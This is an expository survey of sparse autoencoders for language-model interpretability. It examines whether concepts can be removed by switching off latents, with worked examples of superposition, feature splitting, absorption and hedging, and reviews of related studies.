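# Removing concepts from neural networks with sparse autoencoder features: the limits of disentanglement

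## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of removing a concept

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It represents each signal as a sum of a few units from a set of thousands or millions. Many of these units seem to respond to something a person can name, such as text in French, mentions of nurses, or pictures of cats. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use the method mainly to understand a network, but it also suggests a way to edit one. If a unit stands for exactly one concept, switching it off should remove that concept and leave everything else unchanged. Whether it does depends on how closely the units match the concepts.

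### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token through its layers. The numbers a network computes on a given input are its activations. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the main vector at each token is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a change at one layer carries forward to the layers after it. This makes the residual stream a convenient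 place to intervene.

The individual entries of this vector have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. In a famous example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the general idea as a sum: if concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, the activation is $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \ldots$, where each $w_i$ is the direction of one concept. The strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the last step, from strengths to activation, is linear. This "linear representation hypothesis" has a good deal of evidence behind it, but some cases don't fit it neatly. In a few language models, for instance,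 the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which no single direction can capture (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these to store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored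 all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference. When one concept is active, the concepts whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. Shi and colleagues give an example with three concepts (say, "French", "nurse" and "cat") in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two is −1/2. On an input about only a nurse, reading the activation along the three directions gives −1/2 for "French", 1 for "nurse" and −1/2 for "cat". Setting the negative numbers to zero makes the reading exactly right. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, however, their vectors cancel, and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input. Superposition is therefore useful when concepts rarely occur together.

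Superposition may also explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons can also occur without superposition. If the directions of two concepts are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each concept will show up in both neurons, and a rotation can separate them without loss. In either case, switching off a neuron is a poor way to remove a concept.

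### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, slightly adapted, it takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D .$$

The first step is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. (Many papers call latents "features". Shi and colleagues avoid the word, because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is the very thing in question.) The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation: each column of $W_D$ is the decoder direction of one latent, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by how active the latents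 are, plus a constant. The remainder $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total activity of the latents. The setting $\lambda$ fixes the exchange rate between the two.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary size, or width, is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *SAEBench* covers widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, although most practitioners keep L0 between 20 and 200. Anthropic's researchers used up to 33.5 million latents on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The experimenter chooses the width, so it does not measure how many concepts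 the network contains.

The main variants differ in how they decide which latents may be active:

- The ReLU version above relies on the penalty term. The penalty falls whenever activations shrink, even if the same latents stay active, so the version tends to underestimate how strongly a latent should fire.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, which makes L0 a direct choice.
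- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes those below. Its penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their activity.

### Latents as a basis for editing

Bricken and colleagues said that a good decomposition would, among other things, let researchers change a network's behaviour in predictable ways by changing the values of some features. This suggests removing a concept by finding the latents associated with it, setting them to zero or another fixed value, putting the reconstructed activation back into the network, and running the remaining layers.

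The three directions in the plane show why this looked better than deleting a direction outright. Suppose an editor wants to be rid of "French" and removes everything the activation contains along the "French" direction. On the input about the nurse there is no French at all, but the overlap puts −1/2 along that direction, and deleting it lowers the reading for "nurse" from 1 to 3/4. Now suppose the editor has a sparse autoencoder whose latents match the three concepts. On the same input the "French" latent is already at zero, so switching it off does nothing, and "nurse" survives intact. The edit acts only where the latent fires. (The arithmetic is less kind when French and nurses turn up together: the readings for both drop to 1/2 before anyone has edited anything.)

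In an early experiment, whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from text in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could rely on gender instead. A human annotator then read descriptions of the latents that mattered to the classifier and switched off those that looked irrelevant to profession. In the small language model Pythia-70M, the annotator switched off 55 of 67 latents, and accuracy on balanced data for the group with the worst results rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent. Switching off the same number of random latents left it at 24.4 percent, which suggests that the gain depended on which latents were chosen. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose less, from 18.2 to 50.0 percent. But the experiment tested only one task and one unwanted cue, which the experimenters had made perfectly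 predictive, and the annotator knew what to look for.

The recipe assumes that anyone who can identify features for distinct concepts can also steer those concepts separately, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out. This is a causal claim, and finding latents that activate on the right inputs does not establish it.

### Three things "removal" can mean

Removing a concept can mean preventing a classifier from detecting it, stopping a model from expressing it, or deleting the knowledge behind it. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another, and researchers are not always careful to say which they have achieved.

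Hiding has the most exact definition. If the concept is gender, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) calls the edited activations "guarded" when no classifier from a stated family can predict gender from them. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used method for guarding activations, uses linear predictors as the family. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states the condition, no weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. This is equivalent to the average activation being the same for every value of the concept. A nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept. For example, suppose an entry is 0 whenever a concept is absent and +1 or −1, with equal odds, whenever it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so no linear predictor beats the best constant guess, but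 squaring the entry recovers the concept perfectly.

Stopping expression means preventing the model from writing or drawing the concept. *Representation Surgery* (2024) gives the example of a model that, after erasure, may be unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, which does not make it write only harmless text. Conversely, a model that refuses every question about a subject may still represent the subject in its activations, where a classifier can find it.

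Deletion is the most demanding of the aims. In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that the term should apply only when the edited model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set, the training examples whose influence should be removed. The remaining examples are called the retain set. A blanket refusal to answer fails this standard, even though it passes any test that measures forgetting only by wrong answers. The standard is also hard to apply to concepts, because a concept such as "French" does not specify a set of documents. Somebody has to decide whether forgetting French includes forgetting French loanwords in English or the history of France. Yoon and colleagues treat such choices as matters of policy, with no retrained model to check them against.

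Editing with a sparse autoencoder aims to stop a model from expressing a concept. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models, class it as "suppression-intended" because it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the trained weights as they were. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the autoencoder and get the original model back. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee deletion either. Ren and colleagues cite a test of models fine-tuned to forget, in which an attack with specially optimised prompts recovered 54 percent of the supposedly forgotten material. A paper that reports "unlearning" by switching off latents has therefore shown at most suppression, unless it tested for more.

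### Completeness and isolation

Even suppression depends on the completeness and isolation of the chosen latents. Completeness is the degree to which they carry the whole of a concept, and isolation is the degree to which they carry nothing else. Suppose someone tries to stop a model from producing French by switching off a latent that fires on French news reports. If the model still writes French song lyrics, the choice of latents was incomplete. If it stops writing French but starts making mistakes in Spanish, the latent was not isolated.

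A claim of successful removal needs measurements of both the target concept and its neighbours. Otherwise, switching off every latent would pass a test of the target alone, and switching off none would pass a test of the neighbours alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed an evaluation that measures both in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. It involves training a classifier for each concept, switching off the latents for one concept, and checking whether that concept's classifier fails while the others keep working. They concede that the test covers only concepts that people thought to name, which may not be the ones the network uses.

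Removal is also harder than steering, which means pushing a model towards or away from a behaviour. A strong push on a few important latents can change what a model does even when the concept is spread across many others. But setting latents to zero removes a concept's influence completely only if the editor has found all the latents that represent it, as Karvonen and colleagues argue in *SAEBench*.

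The training loss has one term for how closely the decoder rebuilds the activation and another for how much latent activity that took. Neither term refers to concepts or requires latents to vary or act independently of one another. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to train against, so researchers optimise what they can measure and hope that the latents will match concepts. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme example of how this could fail. An infinitely wide autoencoder could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent each time, and it would explain nothing. Ordinary dictionaries are nowhere near that extreme, but they are trained on the same objective. Their loss can fall when several narrow latents replace a general one (feature splitting), or when a general latent stops activating wherever a more specific one has taken over its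 direction (feature absorption).

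## How one concept spreads over many latents

### Feature splitting

A small dictionary may contain a latent that fires on all punctuation marks. A larger dictionary for the same activations may instead contain separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) uses this example to explain feature splitting. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so the decoder direction of the "comma" latent includes the "punctuation" direction, and the same is true of the other two latents. Anyone who wants to remove the concept of punctuation therefore has to find all three.

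Splitting a concept over several latents is often only a nuisance. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with two latents for tokens that start with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. Both are easy to find because they align well with the direction that a classifier uses to detect the letter. For some purposes, two latents are also more useful than one.

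O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced splitting across dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. Their autoencoders worked on embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) of astronomy and computer science abstracts. They matched each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). Some latents recurred almost unchanged, some covered part of an earlier latent's subject, and some had little in common with even their nearest match. Within a single dictionary, they also found "families", in which a broad latent fires together with several narrower ones that rarely fire with each other, so a general latent can exist alongside its finer versions. However, their search linked latents that fire on the same texts, so it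 would tend to miss a general latent that doesn't fire when a narrower one does.

A larger dictionary that splits a concept over several latents may have resolved detail that a smaller one blurred, but training can also favor a split when there is no detail to resolve. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues that used data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The only fact to represent was which cloud a point belonged to, yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two, for sparsity penalties up to quite a high weight. Makelov and colleagues also looked at GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences where a single yes-or-no fact about the position of a name matters. At least ten latents shared this fact, and each fired on a small set of sentences with no apparent theme, so an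 editor could hardly identify these latents from their descriptions.

### How absorption lowers the loss

Absorption leaves the general latent in place, but the latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept. Two concepts are enough to show why. Let the directions for "animal" and "elephant" be perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $q$. Every elephant is an animal, so $q$ never occurs without $p$. An input that contains an animal therefore has activation $p + q$ if the animal is an elephant and $p$ otherwise.

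The dictionary one would hope for has decoder directions $p$ and $q$, with encoders $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(q \cdot h)$, where $h$ is the activation. It reconstructs both cases exactly. Now take a second dictionary with decoder directions

$$p \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p+q}{\sqrt 2},$$

and encoders

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((p-q)\cdot h\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt 2\, q\cdot h\big).$$

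On another animal, the first latent has activation 1 and the second 0, which gives back $p$. On an elephant, the first latent computes $(p-q)\cdot(p+q) = 1 - 1 = 0$, while the second has activation $\sqrt 2$, and $\sqrt 2$ times its decoder direction is $p+q$. This dictionary is therefore exact too, but it is cheaper:

| Input | Hoped-for dictionary: activations | L1 cost | Absorbing dictionary: activations | L1 cost |
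|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal, $p$ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| An elephant, $p+q$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The training loss includes an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. If elephants make up a share $b$ of the inputs, the second dictionary lowers the average loss by about $0.59\,\lambda b$. Its first latent still looks like an "animal" latent, since it fires on dogs, cats and horses, and only on animals. But it doesn't fire on elephants, and the dictionary's reconstruction error doesn't reveal this gap because it is zero. Switching the latent off would leave the animal part of every elephant's representation unchanged.

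The saving depends on the hierarchy. If $q$ could occur alone, the second dictionary would reconstruct it as $p+q$ and incur a reconstruction error. Absorption would become complete splitting if every kind of animal had a latent like the one for elephants, because the "animal" latent would then never fire.

Chanin and colleagues, who named feature absorption, prove a more gradual version. They move a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction into the child's latent and show that for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 the reconstruction stays perfect while the penalty falls. Their cost on an elephant is $2-\delta$, which ends at 1 instead of 1.41 because they let the child's decoder direction grow longer. Many autoencoders with an L1 penalty hold these directions at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty at will by lengthening the directions and reducing the activations to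 match. With that constraint, the cost is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which also falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. So the result survives, with a smaller saving. Nor does it depend on the L1 penalty. Under JumpReLU's penalty, absorption cuts the count of active latents from two to one. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for something else, which improves the reconstruction.

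The proof covers one family of dictionaries in an idealised setting, where directions are perpendicular, concepts are either absent or present at strength 1, and the encoder has no constant terms. Within that family, more absorption always lowers the loss. The proof does not show that an absorbing dictionary has the lowest loss of all possible dictionaries, or that training on a real network would produce one.

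Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial activations made from four concepts with perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When concept 1 occurred only together with concept 0, the latent for concept 0 stopped activating whenever concept 1 was present, and the latent for concept 1 combined the directions of both concepts. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated concepts perfectly. Bussmann and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger tree of concepts.

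Relaxing the assumptions made absorption partial instead of removing it. When concept 0 varied in strength, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the absorbing one. It fired at 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1, and not at all when concept 0 dropped to 0.75. When concept 1 occurred without concept 0 in 5 percent of cases, the latent for concept 0 fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Checking only whether a latent is active would miss both kinds of weakening.

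### The first-letter study

Researchers usually can't tell where a latent in a real language model should have fired. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a concept with a known correct answer, the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") followed by a new word, and the model usually completed them correctly. The model must therefore have the information, and researchers can test how an intervention changes the letter it gives.

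For each letter, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the activation at the word's token. They then found the latent that best matched the probe in each autoencoder from Gemma Scope, an open collection from Google DeepMind. Their main experiments used the autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every layer, with a range of L0 values. In most cases, one or two latents clearly stood out as the "first-letter" latents.

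None of these latents classified as well as the probe. Those from autoencoders with a low L0 had high precision but low recall, meaning they were nearly always right about the letter when they fired but missed many tokens. Latents from autoencoders with a high L0 had high recall but low precision. The best balance of precision and recall came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

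At layer 3, latent 6510 in a 16,000-latent autoencoder looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and most people would think it had nothing to do with spelling. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as latent 6510 does where it fires.

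To find out whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in the difference between the correct letter's score and the average score of the other letters. They kept the reconstruction error in the activation so that only the latent changed. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, and no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, zeroing the latent had no significant effect. The model therefore used the "starts with S" component to identify the letter, not something else about the word "short".

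To count such cases automatically, they used the following procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent and add another as long as this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step catches ordinary splits, such as the one between lowercase and capital L.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
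3. On these tokens, estimate how much zeroing each latent would change the model's answer.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens on which the probe correctly detects the letter. In Gemma Scope, it was higher for autoencoders that were wider or had a lower L0, with mean rates of up to about 0.35. It varied considerably by letter and showed no clear pattern by layer. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders, including some TopK ones, on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. All of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested showed absorption, whatever their width or L0.

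Absorption makes a concept harder to remove than ordinary splitting does. Ranking latents by their alignment with the concept will find both halves of a split, but absorbing latents like 1085 rank far lower. In the cases Chanin and colleagues detected, the absorbing latent typically had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. There may also be many such latents, since each covers only one word or a few. In a small editing experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another. With the best autoencoders, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but some words switched completely and others did not respond. Absorption would produce that pattern, but the researchers did not check whether it was the cause.

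### How far to trust the absorption rate

The procedure probably undercounts absorption. It ignores cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the main latent still fires weakly, and the simulations suggest that weak firing is common. It also fails from about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer, so changing the activation at the word has little effect. Absorption may well continue in those layers, but the procedure can't detect it.

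Shi and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the procedure may overcount absorption. Chanin and colleagues chose its thresholds by hand, and there is no estimate of its false-positive rate. Chanin and colleagues had already said that a range of thresholds would work about equally well, such as anything from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead over the runner-up. The existence of absorption is therefore hard to dispute, but its exact rates remain uncertain. The procedure also measures everything against the direction of a trained probe, which may differ from the one the model uses.

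Spelling may also be an unusually favourable case for absorption. A token's first letter follows from its identity, so any latent for a specific word can take over the letter's direction. There is less evidence from other concepts. Bussmann and colleagues give one example, from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent does not fire on "Lily", which has its own latent. The derivation predicts this pattern, but the example lacks the causal test used in the "short" case.

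Later work mostly uses a version of the test that takes less compute. As *AbsTopK* (2025) describes it, the *SAEBench* version replaces zeroing with a geometric criterion, which counts a latent as absorbing if it is sufficiently aligned with the probe and supplies at least 40 percent of the activation's component along the probe's direction. This works at every layer, but it no longer shows that the model relies on the absorbed component. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2 and reports two scores, one for cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one that also counts partial shortfalls. Rates from the different versions are not interchangeable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the main *SAEBench* scores but left out absorption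 because it diagnoses one specific failure, so the absorption score has not had the same scrutiny as the others.

### No canonical set of latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether splitting and absorption disappear once a dictionary is large enough, so that its latents match the network's real units. A set of units is "canonical" in the paper's sense if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

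They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries, mainly eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. Inserting a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one should reduce the smaller one's reconstruction error if the latent carries information the smaller one lacks. If the smaller dictionary already has that information, the decoder adds it twice and the error grows. Decoder directions predicted the outcome fairly well. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, and the rest tended to increase it.

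In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 were new by this criterion compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary has no similar latent. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10 percent. The other 879, more than half of the larger dictionary, resembled latents that the smaller one already had. Bussmann and colleagues put the share of new latents at only a third when a dictionary doubles in size. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of old latents with their counterparts from a larger dictionary, the number of active latents almost always fell. Much of the added capacity therefore goes into finer versions of old latents, which describe similar information with fewer latents active at once.

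For someone who wants to remove a concept, both ends of the range are awkward. A small dictionary may have no latent for the concept, in which case at least part of it sits in the reconstruction error, where no latent can switch it off. A large dictionary is more likely to cover the concept but also more likely to have divided it up. (How this trade-off plays out in benchmarks is a separate matter, and the results are mixed.)

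To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to represent each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As in the "short" case, the latent for one name seems to also carry the direction for its first letter. The meta-SAE's units also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar size, which suggests that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents from small ones. Given only descriptions of the units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

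The evidence on atomicity is suggestive rather than conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variation in the decoder directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder, subject to the same training pressures as the one it decomposes. As Shi and colleagues note, it uses only the decoder weights and does not test whether the language model treats "scientist" and "German" as separate parts of "Einstein".

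When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of the same size from different random starting points, 94 percent of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Other studies that Shi and colleagues review find less agreement, depending on the training objective and on how the runs are compared. Leask and colleagues found more variation between sizes than between starting points. They conclude that no single size yields a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task. Their experiments cover two language models and no very large dictionaries, so they do not rule out that another method could find canonical units. With current dictionaries, the set of latents for a concept such as French changes with the dictionary's size, so an editor has to search for it again at each size.

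## How several concepts end up in one latent

Absorption occurs only when a dictionary has one latent for "animal" and another for "elephant". A smaller dictionary may have room for only one of them. Training then tends to make that latent point mostly towards "animal", the more common concept, and a little towards "elephant". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and traced it to the reconstruction error.

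### One latent for two concepts

As in the absorption example, let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "animal" and "elephant". Suppose 15 percent of inputs contain some other animal (activation $p$), 5 percent contain an elephant (activation $p+q$), and the rest contain neither (activation 0). The autoencoder has a single latent with direction $w$, of length 1. It is "tied", meaning that the same vector serves as encoder and decoder. Without constant terms or a sparsity penalty, the reconstruction of an activation $h$ is $(w\cdot h)\,w$ whenever $w \cdot h$ is positive, and the squared error is

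$$\lVert h - (w\cdot h)\,w \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - (w\cdot h)^2 .$$

The first term does not depend on $w$, so the best latent makes the average of $(w\cdot h)^2$ as large as possible. This average equals $w^\top M w$, where $M$ is the second-moment matrix, the average of $hh^\top$. In coordinates along $p$ and $q$,

$$M = 0.15\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.05\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.20&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

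The best $w$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is about $(0.957,\ 0.290)$. The "animal" latent therefore contains a fair amount of "elephant".

| Latent | Error on another animal | Error on an elephant | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Hedged, $(0.957, 0.290)$ | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.035 |

The pure latent reconstructs other animals perfectly but misses everything specific to elephants. The hedged latent is somewhat wrong on both, but its average squared error is 30 percent lower because squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones.

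Some hedging reduces the total error, however rare elephants are. Tilting the latent from $p$ towards $q$ by a small angle $\theta$ raises the error on other animals by about $\theta^2$ and lowers the error on elephants by about $2\theta$, so the decrease outweighs the increase when the angle is small enough. If a share $a$ of inputs contains another animal and a share $b$ contains an elephant, the best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2b/a$. When elephants outnumber other animals three to one, the best latent is about $(0.763,\ 0.646)$, which is close to an even mixture.

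A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing. The latent already fires on every elephant, so adding some of $q$ to it doesn't make it fire on more inputs. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss of a single tied latent for two sets of proportions, with and without a penalty, and the loss was always lowest at a mixture.

### Correlation decides what gets mixed in

Hedging does not require a strict hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders with one latent, a separate encoder and decoder, and constant terms on artificial activations made from two perpendicular concepts. They varied how often concept 2 occurred with and without concept 1:

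| Relation | Concept 2 when concept 1 is present | Concept 2 when concept 1 is absent | What the latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Concept 1 only |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Concept 1 minus some of concept 2 |

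A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose the latent fires with activation 1 exactly when concept 1 is present. The squared error is then lowest if the decoder's constant equals the average activation without concept 1, and the decoder direction equals the difference between the averages with and without it. Concept 2 contributes its frequency in the presence of concept 1 minus its frequency in its absence, which gives 0, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 for the four rows. In the independent case, concept 2 goes entirely into the constant, and this is what the trained autoencoder did. (In the parent-and-child case, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1. The eigenvector calculation gives 0.24.)

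A high penalty helps with positive correlation because a latent that contains some of concept 2 also fires when concept 2 occurs alone, which increases the loss. It doesn't help with negative correlation, because there the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. So a latent for French text might contain a negative amount of English, and switching it off would also affect English. When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second latent, it separated the concepts perfectly under both positive and negative correlation, even with a low penalty.

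When one concept is the parent of another, as "animal" is of "elephant", giving the autoencoder a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. Hedging arises because it lowers the reconstruction error, and absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Hedging adds some of the elephant direction to both the encoder and the decoder of the "animal" latent, whereas absorption subtracts that direction from the encoder alone. Hedging is worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption is worse in wide ones, so changing the width can't avoid both.

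To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both the extended dictionary and an unextended copy. An old latent that had contained part of a concept should lose that part from its decoder direction once the concept has its own latent. They compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured how much they differed along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, this "hedging degree" was by far the highest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried. L0 and layer affected it much less than width did.

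Random directions are a rather lenient control, because trained latents tend to point where activations vary most, and old latents may drift that way for reasons other than hedging. Some of what remains at large widths may therefore not be hedging. One example does look like hedging. When the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, the new latent came to fire on CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

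### When an autoencoder can recover the concepts

Enough latents for every concept would end hedging, but concepts could still interfere with each other. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse this case mathematically, under strong assumptions:

- Concepts occur independently of one another, and each is absent with the same probability $S$.
- No two concept directions have a positive inner product. For the main result, overlapping directions must also form opposite pairs or regular polygons.
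- The autoencoder has at least as many latents as there are concepts, tied weights, no constant terms and no sparsity penalty.

The condition on inner products excludes the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, because neighboring directions in a pentagon have positive inner products. It also limits the number of concepts to twice the number of dimensions, far below what superposition allows.

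Even when a dictionary's latents point exactly along the concepts, their activations can differ from the concepts' strengths. In the earlier example of "French", "nurse" and "cat", suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart and an input contains the concepts at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each latent's activation is the strength of its own concept minus half the sum of the other two, with negative values set to zero by ReLU. "French" gives $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$, "nurse" gives $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, and "cat" gives a negative number, which becomes zero. Cui and colleagues use the term "feature vanishing" for the loss of "nurse" and "cat". They also describe "feature shrinking", using an example in which one concept has its own dimension and two others share a second dimension in opposite directions. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest concept no longer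 has the strongest activation.

Their central theorem, that a dictionary of this kind minimises the reconstruction error, is too strong as stated. Four latents, one in each direction along any two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly, which the three latents above do not. But those four latents need not match any of the three concepts, so recovery fails with either dictionary.

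Recovery works when concepts are extremely sparse. As $S$ approaches 1, almost every input that contains any concept contains only one, and ReLU then removes all the interference, as in the earlier example of an input about only a nurse. Cui and colleagues also simulated 200 concepts in 20 dimensions and found that each latent responded to fewer concepts as sparsity increased.

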